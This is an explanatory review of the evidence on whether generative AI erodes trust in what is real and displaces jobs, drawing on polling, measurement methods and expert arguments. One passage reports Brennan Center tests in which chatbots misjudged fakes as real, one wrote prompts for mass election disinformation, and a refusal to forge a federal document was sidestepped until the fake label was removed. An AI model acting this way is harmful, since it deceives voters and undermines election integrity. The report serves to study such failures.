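# Does generative AI distort people's sense of reality and take their jobs? Public belief and the evidence

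## The two claims, and how an effect is measured

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Two worries about the technology have been common since then. One is that it distorts people's sense of reality, because convincing falsehoods have become so easy to make that nobody can tell what is true. The other is that it will take their jobs. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have studied both questions, and their findings often seem to contradict one another, partly because each worry contains several separate claims and a study of one claim may not apply to the others.

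Both worries are older than ChatGPT. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computers, and Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, warned that forged video would damage elections and public trust. ChatGPT added a demonstration that anyone could repeat at home. In January 2023, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave ChatGPT leading prompts on 100 false narratives for the company's *Misinformation Monitor* (2023). The chatbot wrote up 80 of them, according to Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023). The test showed what the chatbot would write for someone who wanted a falsehood, but did not measure how many people wanted one.

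In March 2023, as fear about jobs grew, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated in *GPTs are GPTs* that AI might affect at least half of the tasks of about 19 percent of US workers. On 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, raised both fears in consecutive sentences. It asked whether to let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and then whether to automate away all the jobs. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures. AI-made falsehoods first appeared as a separate category in European fact-checkers' briefings that month, according to *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review for the UK government.

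### What "distorting reality" can mean

The claim about reality could mean that more falsehood circulates, that more people believe falsehoods, that people stop believing what is true, or that chatbots change the views of those who use them. One of these can happen without the others. Fake pictures might reach only people who already believed the story, for example, so that more falsehood circulated but belief in it did not rise. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) sorted the fears that followed ChatGPT into worries about the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation, and argued that all of them were overblown. The worry about quantity concerns supply, while quality and personalisation do harm only if they lead people to believe more of what they see.

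Misinformation is false or misleading information, and researchers call it disinformation when the people who spread it know that it is false. Baird and colleagues point out that a fabricated story can start as disinformation and become misinformation when a reader who believes it passes it on. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or audio recording that shows a person saying or doing something they did not.

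Trust, in what follows, means a person's general readiness to believe a source or a kind of content, whether or not a given item is true. Discernment is the ability to believe true items more than false ones. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend showing people a mix of true and false items and subtracting:

discernment = average rating of true items − average rating of false items

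*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which people rated the accuracy of news. On a scale from 0 to 1, true items averaged 0.60 and false items 0.36. Discernment, the difference between the two, was therefore 0.24. If a year of alarming stories about deepfakes lowered everyone's ratings of all news by 0.2, the averages would drop to 0.40 and 0.16. Discernment would still be 0.24, but trust would be much lower. A researcher who had shown people only false items would conclude that the public had become harder to fool.

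General doubt of this kind makes people reject more true stories than false ones, because most news is true. If a reader's feed holds 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and new suspicion makes the reader reject one more story in ten of each kind, the reader rejects on average 9.5 more true stories and 0.5 more false ones. A quiz with equal numbers of true and false statements can hide this problem, because a person who believes everything gets the same score as a person who believes nothing. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* therefore treats the skill of telling true from false separately from the habit of saying yes or no.

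Because people know that fakes exist, a guilty person can also benefit from dismissing real evidence as fake. Chesney and Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend". For example, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that a computer made it. Nobody has to produce a deepfake for this to work, and the excuse becomes more plausible as the public learns more about deepfakes, so campaigns that warn people about forgery could help liars.

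The claim about chatbots and their users needs different evidence from a count of fakes on social media, because someone who asks a chatbot a question has sought out the answer and can argue with it. To learn whether the conversation changed that person's mind, researchers have to compare views before and after it, or compare people who had the conversation with people who did not.

### What "taking jobs" can mean

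Displacement means that AI does work people once did and fewer people have jobs as a result. An employer may lay people off, or it may keep all its staff and stop replacing those who leave. Counting only layoffs misses the second case, in which the people who lose out are applicants who never got an offer. AI may also leave the number of jobs unchanged but lower pay or change the tasks, as when a translator stops translating and starts correcting a machine's draft.

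When a technology speeds up work, the hours of labour an industry needs can fall or rise, depending on how much more it sells. Those hours are the number of units sold multiplied by the hours each unit takes. Suppose translators sell 1,000 pages a week at one hour a page, and software then halves the time. Translation becomes cheaper and customers buy more. If they buy 1,500 pages, the work falls from 1,000 hours to 750. At 2,000 pages it stays at 1,000 hours, and at 3,000 pages it rises to 1,500, so the industry has to hire. According to *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), the factors that decide whether a technology creates or destroys jobs include this response in demand, how much of the work the technology automates, and whether new tasks emerge.

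Pay depends on which part of the job the software does. By one account, wages can rise when it handles the tasks that need less expertise and customers want more of the specialist's remaining work. Wages can fall when it lets many more people do what only specialists could do before, though employment in the occupation may grow.

### Experiments, and the size of an effect

To show that AI caused something, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. The cleanest method is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the AI tool or sees the fake video. With enough people, the two groups will resemble each other in age, skill, politics and other traits, including ones nobody recorded. Any later difference between them comes from the tool or video, or from chance, and statisticians can work out how large a difference chance would produce.

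A survey experiment does this inside a questionnaire. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, in *The Liar's Dividend*, used five of them to test whether politicians in a scandal benefit from calling the story fake. Williamson, summarising the results in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, writes that a false claim of "fake news" preserved more support than an apology or silence did, but worked less well against video evidence. The method isolates one cause precisely, but respondents read what the researcher shows them and answer soon afterwards. Outside the survey, they might have scrolled past the story or forgotten it within days.

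A field experiment uses random assignment in a real setting. For example, a company might give a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its support staff and compare the two halves' output over several months. Measured effects tend to be smaller in the field than in controlled trials. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. They also note that over 70 percent of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks, unlike much professional work.

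Even a perfect field experiment on workers can't settle whether generative AI takes jobs. It can show that translators with the tool finish sooner, but not whether customers then order more translations or whether translators without the tool lose business to those who have it, because both depend on the market outside the experiment.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations, which measure how much people ordinarily differ. If the average mark on an exam is 60 and about two-thirds of students score between 45 and 75, the standard deviation is 15 marks. A teaching method that adds 3 marks then has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class past about 8 of every 100 classmates. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Pfänder and Altay found that people rated true news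 above false news by 1.12 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical rating of a true story is higher than about 87 percent of the ratings of false ones. People's tendency to err towards doubt was much weaker, at 0.32. An effect measured this way also depends on how much people vary. The same 3 marks would count as 0.3 in a class with a standard deviation of 10, even though the students had learned no more.

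### Exposure scores and the relative employment gap

Economists can't randomly assign AI to some occupations and not others, so they start from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues used a US government database of 19,265 tasks and counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. Human annotators and GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model, judged the tasks.

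The answer depends heavily on what one assumes about the software around the model. By the human annotators' assessments, only 3 percent of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but the figure was as high as 49 percent with other generative models and supporting tools added. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) criticises such scores as opaque. An annotator must make one judgment that weighs the steps of a task a model can do, such as adding up the prices in a restaurant order, against those it cannot, and readers see only the resulting score. More important for the debate about jobs, Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one, so a high score could mean either.

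To study AI's effect on employment, economists combine exposure scores with payroll or census records and track more and less exposed jobs over time. If exposed jobs fall from 100 to 90 while less exposed jobs grow from 100 to 105, the relative employment gap is 14 percent, because 90 is 14 percent below the 105 exposed jobs there would be if they had kept pace. Only 10 of the original 100 exposed jobs were lost, not 14. The other 5 jobs in the gap are ones that would have been added if exposed jobs had grown as fast as less exposed ones.

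Quite different histories can produce similar gaps:

| More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Relative gap | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 → 90 | 100 → 105 | 14% | 200 → 195 |
| 100 → 103 | 100 → 120 | 14% | 200 → 223 |
| 100 → 95 | 100 → 105 | 10% | 200 → 200 |

In the second row, no group has lost jobs. In the third, five people who would have worked in exposed jobs work in less exposed ones instead. They count twice in the gap, once as a loss in the exposed group and once as growth in the comparison group, although total employment is unchanged.

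Something other than AI may cause the gap. A rise in interest rates that hits software firms harder than hospitals would open a gap between programmers and nurses, and so would a hiring boom in hospitals. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before ChatGPT existed, and whether the gap remains when they leave out technology firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made checks of this kind on the payroll records of young Americans in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, but they still call their gap descriptive and decline to call it causal.

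### Belief, effect and forecast

A poll in which most people expect AI to eliminate jobs shows what people expect, but it is weak evidence about jobs, since few respondents have seen more of the labour market than their own workplace and the news. Beliefs also have consequences. The liar's dividend, for example, depends on the public's belief that fakes are everywhere, so liars could dismiss real evidence as fake even if there were hardly any fakes.

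A measured effect is specific to the time, the place and the version of the technology studied. An experiment with a 2023 chatbot, for example, cannot show whether later models have larger effects or whether people have learned to handle them.

Much public confusion comes from reading exposure scores as forecasts. Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate is the best-known case. Newspapers and politicians often took it to mean that nearly half of jobs would disappear. Five years later, in *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) replied that their study "wasn't even a prediction" but an estimate of what machines could technically do over an unspecified number of years. Other researchers who started from the same method had arrived at 9 percent and 14 percent. We can't use employment figures to test which of the three estimates is right, because none of them has a date.

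A forecast for a distant date is testable in principle, but hardly yet. Suppose someone expects AI to displace 40 percent of jobs by 2046, with the share doubling every two years. Ten doublings in twenty years multiply the starting share by 1,024, so the share in 2026 would be about 0.04 percent. That is four jobs in every 10,000, too few to detect in labour statistics against the ordinary movement of the economy. Even in 2036 the share would be only 1.25 percent. This forecaster would therefore expect flat employment figures today, as would someone who thinks AI will never displace anyone.

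Today's figures do bear on forecasts that specify how quickly jobs will disappear. If the same 40 percent were lost at a steady pace, two jobs in every hundred would disappear each year, and a few years of stable employment would be strong evidence against the claim. But a gap that has opened among one group of workers since 2022 may widen, stop growing or close, so extending it in a straight line to 2046 adds an assumption that is not in the payroll records.

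## What the public believes

Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. In a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, 52 percent said they were more concerned than excited, 9 percent more excited than concerned, and 37 percent equally concerned and excited. In 2021, 37 percent were more concerned and 18 percent more excited, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

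Concern did not climb steadily in between. It stood at 38 percent in 2022, jumped to 52 percent in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The total has been flat for three years partly because age groups moved in opposite directions:

| Share more concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
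| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% |

Adults under 30 were the least worried group in 2021, but 2026 is the first year a majority of them are more concerned than excited. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern has fallen by 12 points since 2023. Americans worry more than they did in 2021, and young Americans worry more every year or two, but the country as a whole was just as concerned in 2023.

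Answers to some other questions did become more negative in 2026. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October. More people than before thought AI was moving too fast, and the shares expecting it to harm the environment and schools rose sharply, with young adults driving the rise. Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults in May and found that 39 percent think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025 but about the same as the 40 percent in 2023. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) describes this as a reversal after two years of improving attitudes.

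How lopsided public opinion on AI looks depends on which answers a survey offers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that had recruited people at random, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. Many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In Pew's survey 37 percent did, and in Gallup's 52 percent did, while only 9 percent in each chose the positive answer. Quinnipiac University's national telephone poll offered no middle answer when it asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34 percent chose good and 55 percent chose harm.

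Some findings hardly change with the wording of the question. In February, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64 percent said so in a poll by AP-NORC, a centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The online pollster YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71 percent in May.

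### Jobs in general and one's own job

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew's June survey, Gallup's May survey, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, and a YouGov (2026) poll for the Economist in February all asked about it, in different words:

| Poll | Period in the question | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Earlier share expecting fewer |
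|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | next 20 years | 71% | 5% | 64% (2024) |
| Gallup, May | next 10 years | 79% | 6% | 73% (2025) |
| Quinnipiac, March | none | 70% | 7% | 56% (April 2025) |
| YouGov, February | none | 63% | 7% | about the same (September 2025) |

The 6 percent for Gallup comes from Semafor's report on the survey. The results range from 63 to 79 percent partly because the share of people with no opinion varied. In Pew's survey 14 percent were not sure, and in YouGov's about 18 percent gave none of the three main answers. Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting fewer jobs was 83 percent for Pew, 77 percent for YouGov and 74 percent for Quinnipiac, so Gallup's 79 percent no longer stands out. More surprisingly, Gallup did not get a lower number than Pew even though it asked about a period half as long. Many respondents may be giving a general opinion about AI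 and work without thinking much about the time frame.

People are much calmer about their own jobs. Of the workers in Quinnipiac's sample, 30 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 percent in April 2025, while 69 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, suggested that people would rather predict a tougher market than picture themselves losing out in it. That may be so, but the two answers are compatible without wishful thinking. If AI removed 5 percent of all jobs, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would 95 of every 100 workers who expected to keep theirs. The gap between the 70 percent who predicted fewer jobs and the 30 percent who worried about their own would suggest bias only if people expected most workers to lose their jobs. The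 pollsters did not ask how large people expected the losses to be.

Polls differ on whether young adults are the most pessimistic about jobs. In Quinnipiac's survey, 81 percent of adults born in 1997 or later expected fewer job opportunities, more than in any older generation. In Gallup's, 75 percent of those aged 18 to 29 expected fewer jobs, below the national average and well below the 84 percent among people aged 45 to 59. Pew found young adults as pessimistic as those aged 30 to 64, and CBS News (2026), which surveyed 2,064 adults with YouGov in May, found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities" and the others about jobs, and people looking for a first job may well answer the two questions differently. Both Pew and Gallup found that young adults had become more pessimistic, by 12 points in two years in Pew's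 surveys and by 13 points in one year in Gallup's.

People who expect AI to reduce jobs do not necessarily expect it to weaken the economy. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey by Axios and the polling firm CivicScience, in which more than 7,300 adults, on the whole, expected AI to bring growth but not jobs. In YouGov's February survey, by contrast, 45 percent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on the economy and 16 percent a mostly positive one. Someone who thinks AI will make the country richer but leave most people no better off could predict growth in the first survey and still answer "mostly negative" in the second.

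### Whether AI makes it harder to know what is true

AP-NORC surveyed 1,036 adults about AI and information between 29 July and 10 August for *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Of these, 46 percent thought AI would make complicated information easier to understand, but only 22 percent thought AI would make it easier to know which information about the government is true. Another question found that 35 percent thought AI would make false information harder to correct. Twenty percent said it was easy to check whether information from AI was accurate. Nine percent were extremely or very confident that such information was reliable, while 49 percent were not very or not at all confident.

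The same people also doubted information from sources other than chatbots. Forty-three percent had trouble working out whether what candidates said was true, and about half thought each party's campaign messages were rarely or never factual. Between 2024 and 2026, trust in federal information on health care fell from 26 to 16 percent, and trust in federal information on elections and politics fell from 22 to 13 percent. AI may have contributed to this distrust, but the poll can't show how much.

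Many Americans nevertheless think they can spot a fake. In Quinnipiac's survey 56 percent were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real video or recording from an AI-generated one, yet 28 percent had shared a video that they later found out was AI-made. The most confident generation was also the one that most often admitted a mistake:

| Generation | Confident of spotting a fake | Has shared a video later found to be AI-made |
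|---|---|---|
| Born 1997–2008 | 76% | 38% |
| Born 1981–1996 | 70% | 35% |
| Born 1965–1980 | 55% | 25% |
| Born 1946–1964 | 35% | 18% |
| Born 1928–1945 | 21% | 12% |

These figures don't show that young people are overconfident. Young people probably share more videos, which gives them more chances to be fooled, and the second column counts only the fakes that somebody noticed. An 80-year-old who shared three fakes and never found out would have answered "no". Measuring how well people spot fakes requires a discernment test.

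### A British comparison

Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 British adults online in December 2025, and their results look much more positive. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports that between 63 and 71 percent of people trust chatbots at least somewhat for information on elections, health, legal matters, climate change and public services. People trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, but less than experts or online search. Seventy-seven percent were enthusiastic about the possible benefits, and 70 percent were worried about the risks.

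Much of the gap between the British figure and Quinnipiac's finding that only 21 percent of Americans think they can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time comes from which answers are counted as trust. Another 49 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents said they could trust AI "only some of the time". Including them, 70 percent of Americans extend some trust to AI, about the same as in Britain. The two scales are not equivalent, and "only some of the time" expresses limited trust, but the comparison does not show that the British trust chatbots three times as much as Americans do.

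The British sample also leans towards enthusiasts. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and they warn that its members are more comfortable online than the general public. Among their respondents, 93 percent had used a chatbot, compared with 58 percent in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. This matters because regular users rated the technology almost 19 points higher than other people did on a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), after allowing for age, sex, education and politics. The average for the whole sample was 56.7.

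About 68 percent of the sample used chatbots at least weekly, against 35 percent in the Ipsos survey. If regular users score 19 points above the rest, the rest must average about 44. As a rough correction, a population with 35 percent regular users would then average about 50, the midpoint of the scale. Britain may still be less hostile to AI than America, but this survey is weak evidence that Britain is favourable to it.

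Evidence from other countries is thinner. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Brauner and colleagues, in which 122 Germans saw cybersecurity as the most critical risk and thought threats to careers unlikely. The study is small and early, so it mainly shows that worry about jobs is not universal.

### Why use rises while opinion sours

Americans have taken up AI quickly. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never use it in everyday life fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November, and the share who use it daily rose from 14 to 21 percent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, puts chatbot users at 49 percent, up from 33 percent in 2024. The earlier survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot and the later one asked whether they ever use one, but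 the new wording seems, if anything, stricter.

Trust in what AI produces has been low and steady. Quinnipiac's 21 percent was largely unchanged from a year earlier. Newspapers often report rising use and falling trust, but the trust that has slipped is in the institutions around AI. Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. In Pew's surveys, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62 percent in 2024 to 67 percent.

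It can make sense to use a tool one trusts "only some of the time", for example by asking a chatbot for ideas and checking anything important. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15 percent of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 percent a year before, and that 57 percent of those who ever do so run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. They keep using chatbots anyway, which would be reasonable if they could tell the good answers from the bad. But AP-NORC found that only one adult in five thinks AI's information is easy to verify, which gives some reason to doubt that they can.

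One explanation for the souring of opinion is that people are more pessimistic about society than about their own lives. In Pew's February survey, 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 percent a positive one. For themselves, 31 percent expected a negative effect and 23 percent a positive one. More people also said chatbots helped their productivity (30 percent) than hurt it (5 percent). The difference between people's views of society and of their own lives explains why some use AI and still disapprove of it, but not why opinion has changed over time, unless that difference has grown. Adults under 30 were also more negative than older adults about AI's effect on both society and themselves.

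A second possible explanation is that people dislike AI because they have little experience with it. If so, users should think better of it than non-users, and heavy users do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March. Among heavy users, 34 percent were negative about AI and 23 percent were positive, compared with 46 percent and 11 percent of non-users. But light users were as negative as non-users, at 47 percent, and heavy use could be a result of liking chatbots rather than a cause. Differences by age also don't fit the explanation well. Pew found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet concern has grown most among the young.

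Experience explains beliefs about the labour market even less well. In Quinnipiac's survey, 49 percent of white-collar workers and 18 percent of blue-collar workers used AI on the job, but almost identical shares, 71 and 73 percent, expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Most of the blue-collar workers who expected this cannot have learned it from using AI at work.

Knowledge of AI seems to strengthen feelings in both directions. Quinnipiac asked people how much they knew about it:

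| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very or somewhat excited | Very concerned | Expect more harm than good in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 44% | 50% | 54% |
| A good amount | 44% | 39% | 53% |
| Just some | 37% | 35% | 55% |
| Hardly anything | 12% | 31% | 61% |

The top row covers about one respondent in seven, or roughly 200 people, so its figures could be off by some nine points either way. Even so, the people in this table who say they know the most are the most likely to be very concerned, which gives little support to the idea that a better-informed public would stop worrying.

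In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, against 17 percent of the public. The experts may know something that other people do not, but they also chose the field, and it pays them. Loakman and Lin raise this conflict of interest in their 2025 survey, in which 31 percent of 76 practitioners, but only 4 percent of 212 members of the public, thought companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without consent. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the exact percentages mean little outside the sample. A survey also cannot separate the influence of practitioners' expertise from that of their personal stake in AI.

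People most readily offer media coverage as the explanation, but these polls test it least. It fits the finding that people are more pessimistic about the country than about themselves, since most of what anyone knows about the national job market comes second-hand. There has also been plenty of coverage. The Next Web reports that Meta and Microsoft cut 23,000 jobs on one day in April 2026, and that both cited their investment in AI. Readers of such a headline may not distinguish cutting staff to pay for data centres from replacing them with software. But Quinnipiac breaks its answers down by party, age, income, education and knowledge of AI, not by what people read or watch. Showing that coverage changes minds would take an experiment, or repeated interviews with the same people.

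Party politics probably explains part of the trend in trust. In 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under a Republican president, the figure had fallen 9 points to 61 percent among Republicans and risen 20 points to 74 percent among Democrats, while the national average had moved only 5 points. The parties also differ on the dangers. In September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

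### What the answers leave open

Respondents who expect employment to be 1 percent lower in 2046 and those who expect half of all jobs to vanish both choose "fewer jobs." The rise from 64 to 71 percent means that more people now expect some loss. It doesn't show whether the expected loss has grown or whether any jobs have already been lost.

Respondents also have to decide for themselves what "AI" means. Quinnipiac described it as technology that lets computers do tasks humans typically do, such as creating text and images and making decisions. This covers both chatbots and software that screens loan applications. In 2021 Pew referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" that recognise speech or pictures. Roser notes that this wording later changed. The change seems to have had little effect, because the 2022 result was almost the same and the jump in concern came in 2023. But some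 people who became concerned that year were probably thinking of a different technology than before.

Polls of volunteers need more caution than polls of people chosen at random. Roser left volunteer polls out of his comparison and gives an example of why. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked the same question of its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 percent. YouGov and Prolific both poll volunteers. Their results on AI mostly agree with those from random samples. This gives some reassurance about the broad picture, but less about differences of a few points between age groups.

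Better employment data may not settle the matter for the public. According to AP-NORC, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information on jobs and unemployment fell from 25 percent in 2024 to 15 percent in 2026.

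## The case that AI is eroding trust and taking jobs

Polls show how many people worry about AI, but much less about why. The most developed arguments come from specialists. Those about truth come from researchers who examine suspect images and groups that work on election security. The most prominent warnings about jobs come from inside the AI industry, above all from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

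### Cheap fakes and slow checks

Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary in 2024, voters got automated phone calls in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them to "save your vote" for the general election. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). At that price, a forger can make a hundred fakes and still benefit if only one of them spreads.

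Fakes have also become harder to spot. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on detecting doctored images for more than two decades. In a spring 2026 lecture, he showed students how quickly fakes had improved. Those from the war in Ukraine had discoloured explosions and misshapen buildings, those from Gaza were much better, and by the start of the Iran war short AI clips were essentially indistinguishable from real footage. UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026) excerpts the New York Times profile that describes the lecture. Farid's research found that most people can no longer tell a real photograph from a generated one, according to beSpacific's *The World's Leading Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*, which quotes the profile's opening.

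Farid's tools can still catch many fakes. One measures the slight changes in skin colour as the heart pumps blood through a face, which an AI avatar lacks. He was confident that he could solve almost any case, but each one takes time, and the half-life of an average social media post is less than 90 seconds. If attention kept halving at that rate, about one ten-thousandth of it would remain after 20 minutes, which is when Farid considers the contest "basically over". But a fake that does serious damage, unlike an average post, may circulate for days, so a correction can still reach part of its audience.

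His other statements in 2026 were gloomier. In The Orcasonian's *In the age of A.I., Hany Farid is struggling to prove what's*, another extract from the profile, he predicts that human vision will be "utterly useless" for this purpose within a year or two. In July he said that deepfakes were evading tools he had created to spot them, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports that by October he was estimating that half of widely viewed online content is fake, though this is an expert's estimate, not a count.

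People may ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, whose team had tested chatbots on AI-made images supporting election conspiracy theories. Norden called the chatbots "terrible" at telling whether the images were real. By his account, they often said fakes were real, including some they had made themselves, and credited them to real photographers.

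The same team tested how easily it could produce such images in bulk. All the chatbots helped plan convincing content, but most refused to write a hundred prompts for generating it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote them, and every tool the team then used produced at least some deceptive material. Refusals were also easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT would not forge a document from a federal agency, but offered a joke version from the "Department of Hypothetical Security". Another version then changed the name to the Department of Homeland Security and removed the label marking the document as fake.

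Since August 2026, a California law has required companies to embed a hidden marker in the images their tools generate. The law doesn't require each company's detector to read other companies' markers, so someone checking a picture may have to try several detectors. A picture from a tool the law doesn't cover may have no marker at all.

Language models also make it inexpensive to tailor a falsehood to each reader. A printed leaflet has to suit everyone who receives it, while a language model can write one version for a retired farmer who worries about mail ballots and another for a student who distrusts voting machines. Norden's hundred prompts show that producing many versions is easy, but they don't show that a tailored falsehood convinces more people than a generic one, which this part of the argument requires.

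### When real evidence stops counting

Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford's law school, told Walker (2026), for *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that he worries more about the liar's dividend than about fakes duping people. Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, a joint project of Stanford and the University of Southern California, gave The American Prospect an example. After Alex Pretti died in an encounter with immigration officers in Minneapolis, people dismissed genuine videos of an earlier confrontation between him and officers. Rose argues that neither courts nor public debate can work well if people don't trust visual evidence.

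Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, adds that constant vigilance is tiring, so people may come to assume everything is fake until proven otherwise. This general doubt would mostly affect true stories.

AI-generated video can mislead people whether they believe it or dismiss it. In a 2026 campaign advertisement, Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, used a realistic AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, to deliver some of Talarico's most controversial remarks. The remarks were largely real, but the video changed some of the wording and left out some of the context. Viewers who took it for genuine would believe that Talarico had said things he hadn't, while those who dismissed it as a deepfake might conclude that he had never said anything of the kind. A label may not solve the problem because, according to the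 philosopher Cailin O'Connor, bad feelings about a politician can persist even after people know a video was synthetic.

R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* accepts that AI affected the 2024 elections far less than expected, but warns that better tools could cause real harm in 2026. The American Prospect gives two reasons for the small effect. Fakes often had telltale flaws, such as hands with too many fingers, and campaigns feared a backlash if voters caught them using AI. The flaws have mostly gone, but fear of a backlash may still restrain some campaigns, since Kreps thinks Paxton took an unnecessary risk when he could have relied on the real quotations.

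### AI as a substitute for office work in general

Earlier machines that did one task left people free to move to other tasks. Amodei argues that AI is closer to a "general labor substitute for humans" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*. If so, a bookkeeper who retrains as a paralegal may find AI doing that work as well. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* adds that training an advanced model is expensive but running more copies of it is cheap, so AI that can do one person's job can soon do the same job everywhere.

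The argument also depends on how fast AI improves. Economies have adjusted to new machines partly because cheaper goods found more buyers and people specialised in what they were still relatively good at. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the pace of AI may overwhelm both mechanisms. For example, if retraining takes two years and AI learns the new occupation in one, the worker will finish too late. Ojha writes in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* that Amodei thinks slow adoption by large companies only delays the problem, since start-ups with few employees will replace firms that hesitate.

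On this view, junior office work is the most vulnerable because so much of it consists of tasks that chatbots already do, such as summarising documents and drafting reports. Aneesh Raman, a LinkedIn executive, warned in May 2025 that AI was breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder". First-year lawyers, for example, used to learn their trade by reviewing documents. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately but runs short of experienced staff perhaps ten years later. It may hope to recruit senior staff trained by other firms, but that fails if every firm does the same.

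This point about training is in tension with the claim that AI will keep improving, because if AI soon does senior work too, firms won't need the senior workers they failed to train. The damage to training matters most if AI gets good enough to replace beginners and then stops improving.

### Amodei's forecast and what followed

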